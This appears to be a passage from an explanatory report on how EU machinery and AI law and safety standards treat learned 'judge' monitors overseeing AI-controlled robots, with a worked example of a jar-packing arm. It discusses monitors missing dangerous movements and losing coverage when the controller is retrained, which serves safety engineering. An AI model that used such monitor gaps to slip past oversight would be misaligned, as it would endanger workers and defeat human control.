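Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Manufacturers have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, so a fallback controller is accepted but not compulsory. The article does not specify which measure of accuracy to use, so a manufacturer could report a high AUROC for a judge whose alarms are not worth acting on.

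### Protection first, warnings last

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. (Some older summaries give 14 January, the date before a correction.) It sets the order in which a manufacturer must deal with each risk:

1. Remove the hazard, or reduce the risk through the machine's design.
2. Add protective measures against the risks that remain.
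3. Inform users about any risk that is still left.

A warning belongs to the third step. If an arm could hit a worker and a fence or an automatic stop would prevent it, the manufacturer cannot fit a warning light instead. The regulation also directs manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which counts against a design where someone must watch an arm all day in case the judge raises an alarm.

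The regulation requires an emergency stop on every machine except those that are hand-held or hand-guided and those on which it would not reduce the risk. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode and stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Releasing it must not restart the machine. The regulation describes emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer cannot leave out a guard because an operator could press the button.

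Other rules affect how a judge may override the AI. Once the machine receives a stop command, nothing may prevent it from stopping. An object the machine is holding must not fall, so a gripper that opens when it loses power could break the rules even if stopping the arm was the right decision. After a stop, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this does not create a hazard. A system that returns control to the AI can therefore be lawful, but its designers have to show that the return is safe.

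The regulation addresses the choice between warning and override most directly in its rules for autonomous mobile machines, such as warehouse robots. If such a machine has a remote supervisor, it must alert that person to dangerous situations that require intervention. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run while the supervisory function is off. The machine must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even while following the supervisor's orders. A judge could provide the alerts, but the machine must still avoid hitting someone if the supervisor does not respond.

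### When the judge is the protection

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A judge that stops runs it predicts will fail, in order to save time, does not normally fit this definition. The AI Act's amended definition of a safety component depends partly on intended purpose, and the amendment's introduction excludes AI meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance. But the definition still covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the duties just by calling a judge an efficiency tool.

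If a safety function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. By contrast, the maker of a conventional light curtain, which stops a machine when someone breaks a beam of light, can assess the product itself if it follows officially recognised standards that cover all the requirements.

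The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, expects the term to include a network that stops learning before sale. It argues that the risk comes from learned behaviour, whenever the learning took place. But some passages of the regulation suggest a narrower meaning. They refer to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life and to its "learning phase". These phrases fit systems that keep changing better than a network with fixed weights.

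Most of the judges in laboratory studies have fixed weights, so it matters which reading is correct. Under the narrower reading, a fixed judge that detects people would probably fall into the same category as the light curtain. Its maker could avoid assessment by a notified body only by following recognised standards that cover AI, and EUROGIP says none are available yet under the Machinery Regulation. A judge that detects something else, such as a slipping load, might not need outside assessment unless it counted as a "logic unit" for safety functions, which is another listed category.

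The Commission is preparing a legally non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, published by a seller of machine-safety software, reports that in October 2026 the drafters had not fully agreed on the part of the Commission's guide about AI safety functions.

A second problem is that when a machine has a built-in learned safety system, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), which these organisations use as shared guidance. Terrosi and colleagues found that a monitor's coverage can fall when the controller improves. A type-examination certificate can last up to five years, and a manufacturer might retrain a robot's controller several times in that period. The manufacturer has to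 report changes that may affect the approved product's compliance, but it may not realise that a change to the controller affects the judge.

The regulation also prohibits the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. The control system must also record data on safety-related decisions made by software and keep them for a year. These records could help investigators work out whether a judge missed a failure or detected it too late.

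### What the technical standards ask

Standards are usually voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has officially listed, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), reviewers had nearly finished checking about 670 existing standards against the new regulation. The Commission plans to list older standards with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to meet the AI requirements that the Commission adds.

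| Standard | What it asks of a monitor or stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, electronic safety systems in general | A reliability target and a strict development process for each safety function | Second edition from 2010, with a third in preparation |
| ISO 13849-1, machine control systems | A "performance level" for each safety function, and a design that limits the effect of faults | Fourth edition, 2023 |
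| ISO 10218, industrial robots | An emergency stop for people and a protective stop for safety devices | Both parts revised in 2025 |
| ASTM F3269, runtime assurance for aircraft | A trusted monitor and recovery function around an unproven one | 2021 edition |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, AI and functional safety | Guidance only, with no requirements | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, successor to TR 5469 | Requirements for AI in safety functions, with guidance and examples | Still a draft in 2025 |

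Safety functions on industrial robots must often meet performance level d of ISO 13849-1, which requires that a function fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Robot makers often combine level d with a "Category 3" design, in which no single fault can disable the function. For example, two separate channels can each stop the arm, so the second still works if a relay in the first sticks.

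Suppose a robot's AI makes a movement that would injure someone once in 100 hours, and a judge misses 5% of these movements. That is one missed movement in 2,000 hours, which is 500 times the limit for level d. To stay below the limit, the judge would have to miss fewer than one in 10,000 of these movements. Even with no misses, a test would need about 30,000 independent dangerous movements to support that figure with 95% confidence.

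This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the standards apply such figures mainly to random hardware faults and address design mistakes through careful specification, review and testing. A judge's errors are more like design mistakes, since the same image produces the same wrong verdict every time. But engineers cannot review a large network's weights the way they review ordinary code. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels.

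ISO 10218 distinguishes the emergency stop, which a person operates, from the protective stop, which a safety device triggers. A judge that only signals the robot's ordinary software to pause doesn't have to meet the reliability target for either stop. But if people's safety depends on the pause, everything from the judge's sensor to the brakes has to meet the target for a protective stop.

ASTM F3269 applies the idea of the Simplex architecture to aircraft. The monitor and the recovery function need assurance that matches the danger. If the monitor is a learned judge, its developers still have to assure a learned component, now the judge instead of the controller. A learned judge fits more easily as an early trigger in addition to the monitor.

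ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes AI that forms part of a safety function from AI that reduces risk further but whose failure would still leave the risk acceptable. The second use is much easier to justify. It matches Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal for a learned safety system backed by a simple guard.

### A factory robot with a learned judge

Suppose a company sells an AI-controlled robot arm in the EU in March 2027. The arm packs glass jars, and workers sometimes reach into its work area. A learned judge reads the camera images and the controller's internal activity, and an amber light comes on when its verdict is "invalid".

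| Duty | Is the amber light enough? | What else the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people away from dangerous moving parts | No | A locked guard, or a scanner that stops the arm |
| Allow a person to stop the arm in an emergency | No | An emergency stop that works in every mode |
| Stay within the defined task and space | No | Limits that the control system enforces |
| Avoid dropping a jar after a stop | No | A gripper that holds on without power |
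| Signal a dangerous fault while nobody is supervising | Yes, if people can easily notice it | A way to check that the light works |
| Warn about risks that remain after protection | Partly | Written instructions |
| Allow effective oversight (expected by August 2028) | Partly | A way to stop the arm safely, and information about the judge's limits |

The simplest design uses a conventional laser scanner and a protective stop to keep workers safe. The company can add the judge to slow the arm when a jar seems likely to slip. If the scanner and other safeguards provide all the protection people need, the judge is probably not a safety function and doesn't need assessment by a notified body. The judge must not be able to cancel or delay the scanner's stop.

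The company could instead remove the scanner and rely on the judge to recognise a worker's hand. The regulation does not prohibit this, and it lists learned safety components. But under Intertek's reading, a notified body would have to assess the judge, and the company would need convincing evidence that it rarely misses a hand. The arm would also have to stop if the judge's camera or computer failed, because the failure of any part of a protective device must stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting. The amber light alone would not meet that requirement, even if the judge never made a mistake.

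The regulation does not require the protective stop to be conventional or separate from the AI, but a conventional stop is the practical choice because engineers know how to show that it is reliable. Protection is harder when no simple sensor can measure the danger, such as a hairline crack that will make a jar shatter when the gripper tightens. A learned judge may then be the only automatic protection available, and it will miss some cracks.

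Under the regulation, errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Read strictly, this would rule out any judge that sometimes misses a danger. But the regulation allows for the possibility that current technology may not meet every objective, and then requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. It sets no acceptable miss rate, so the company and the notified body would have to agree on one. Alternatively, the company could put a screen around the arm to catch the glass.
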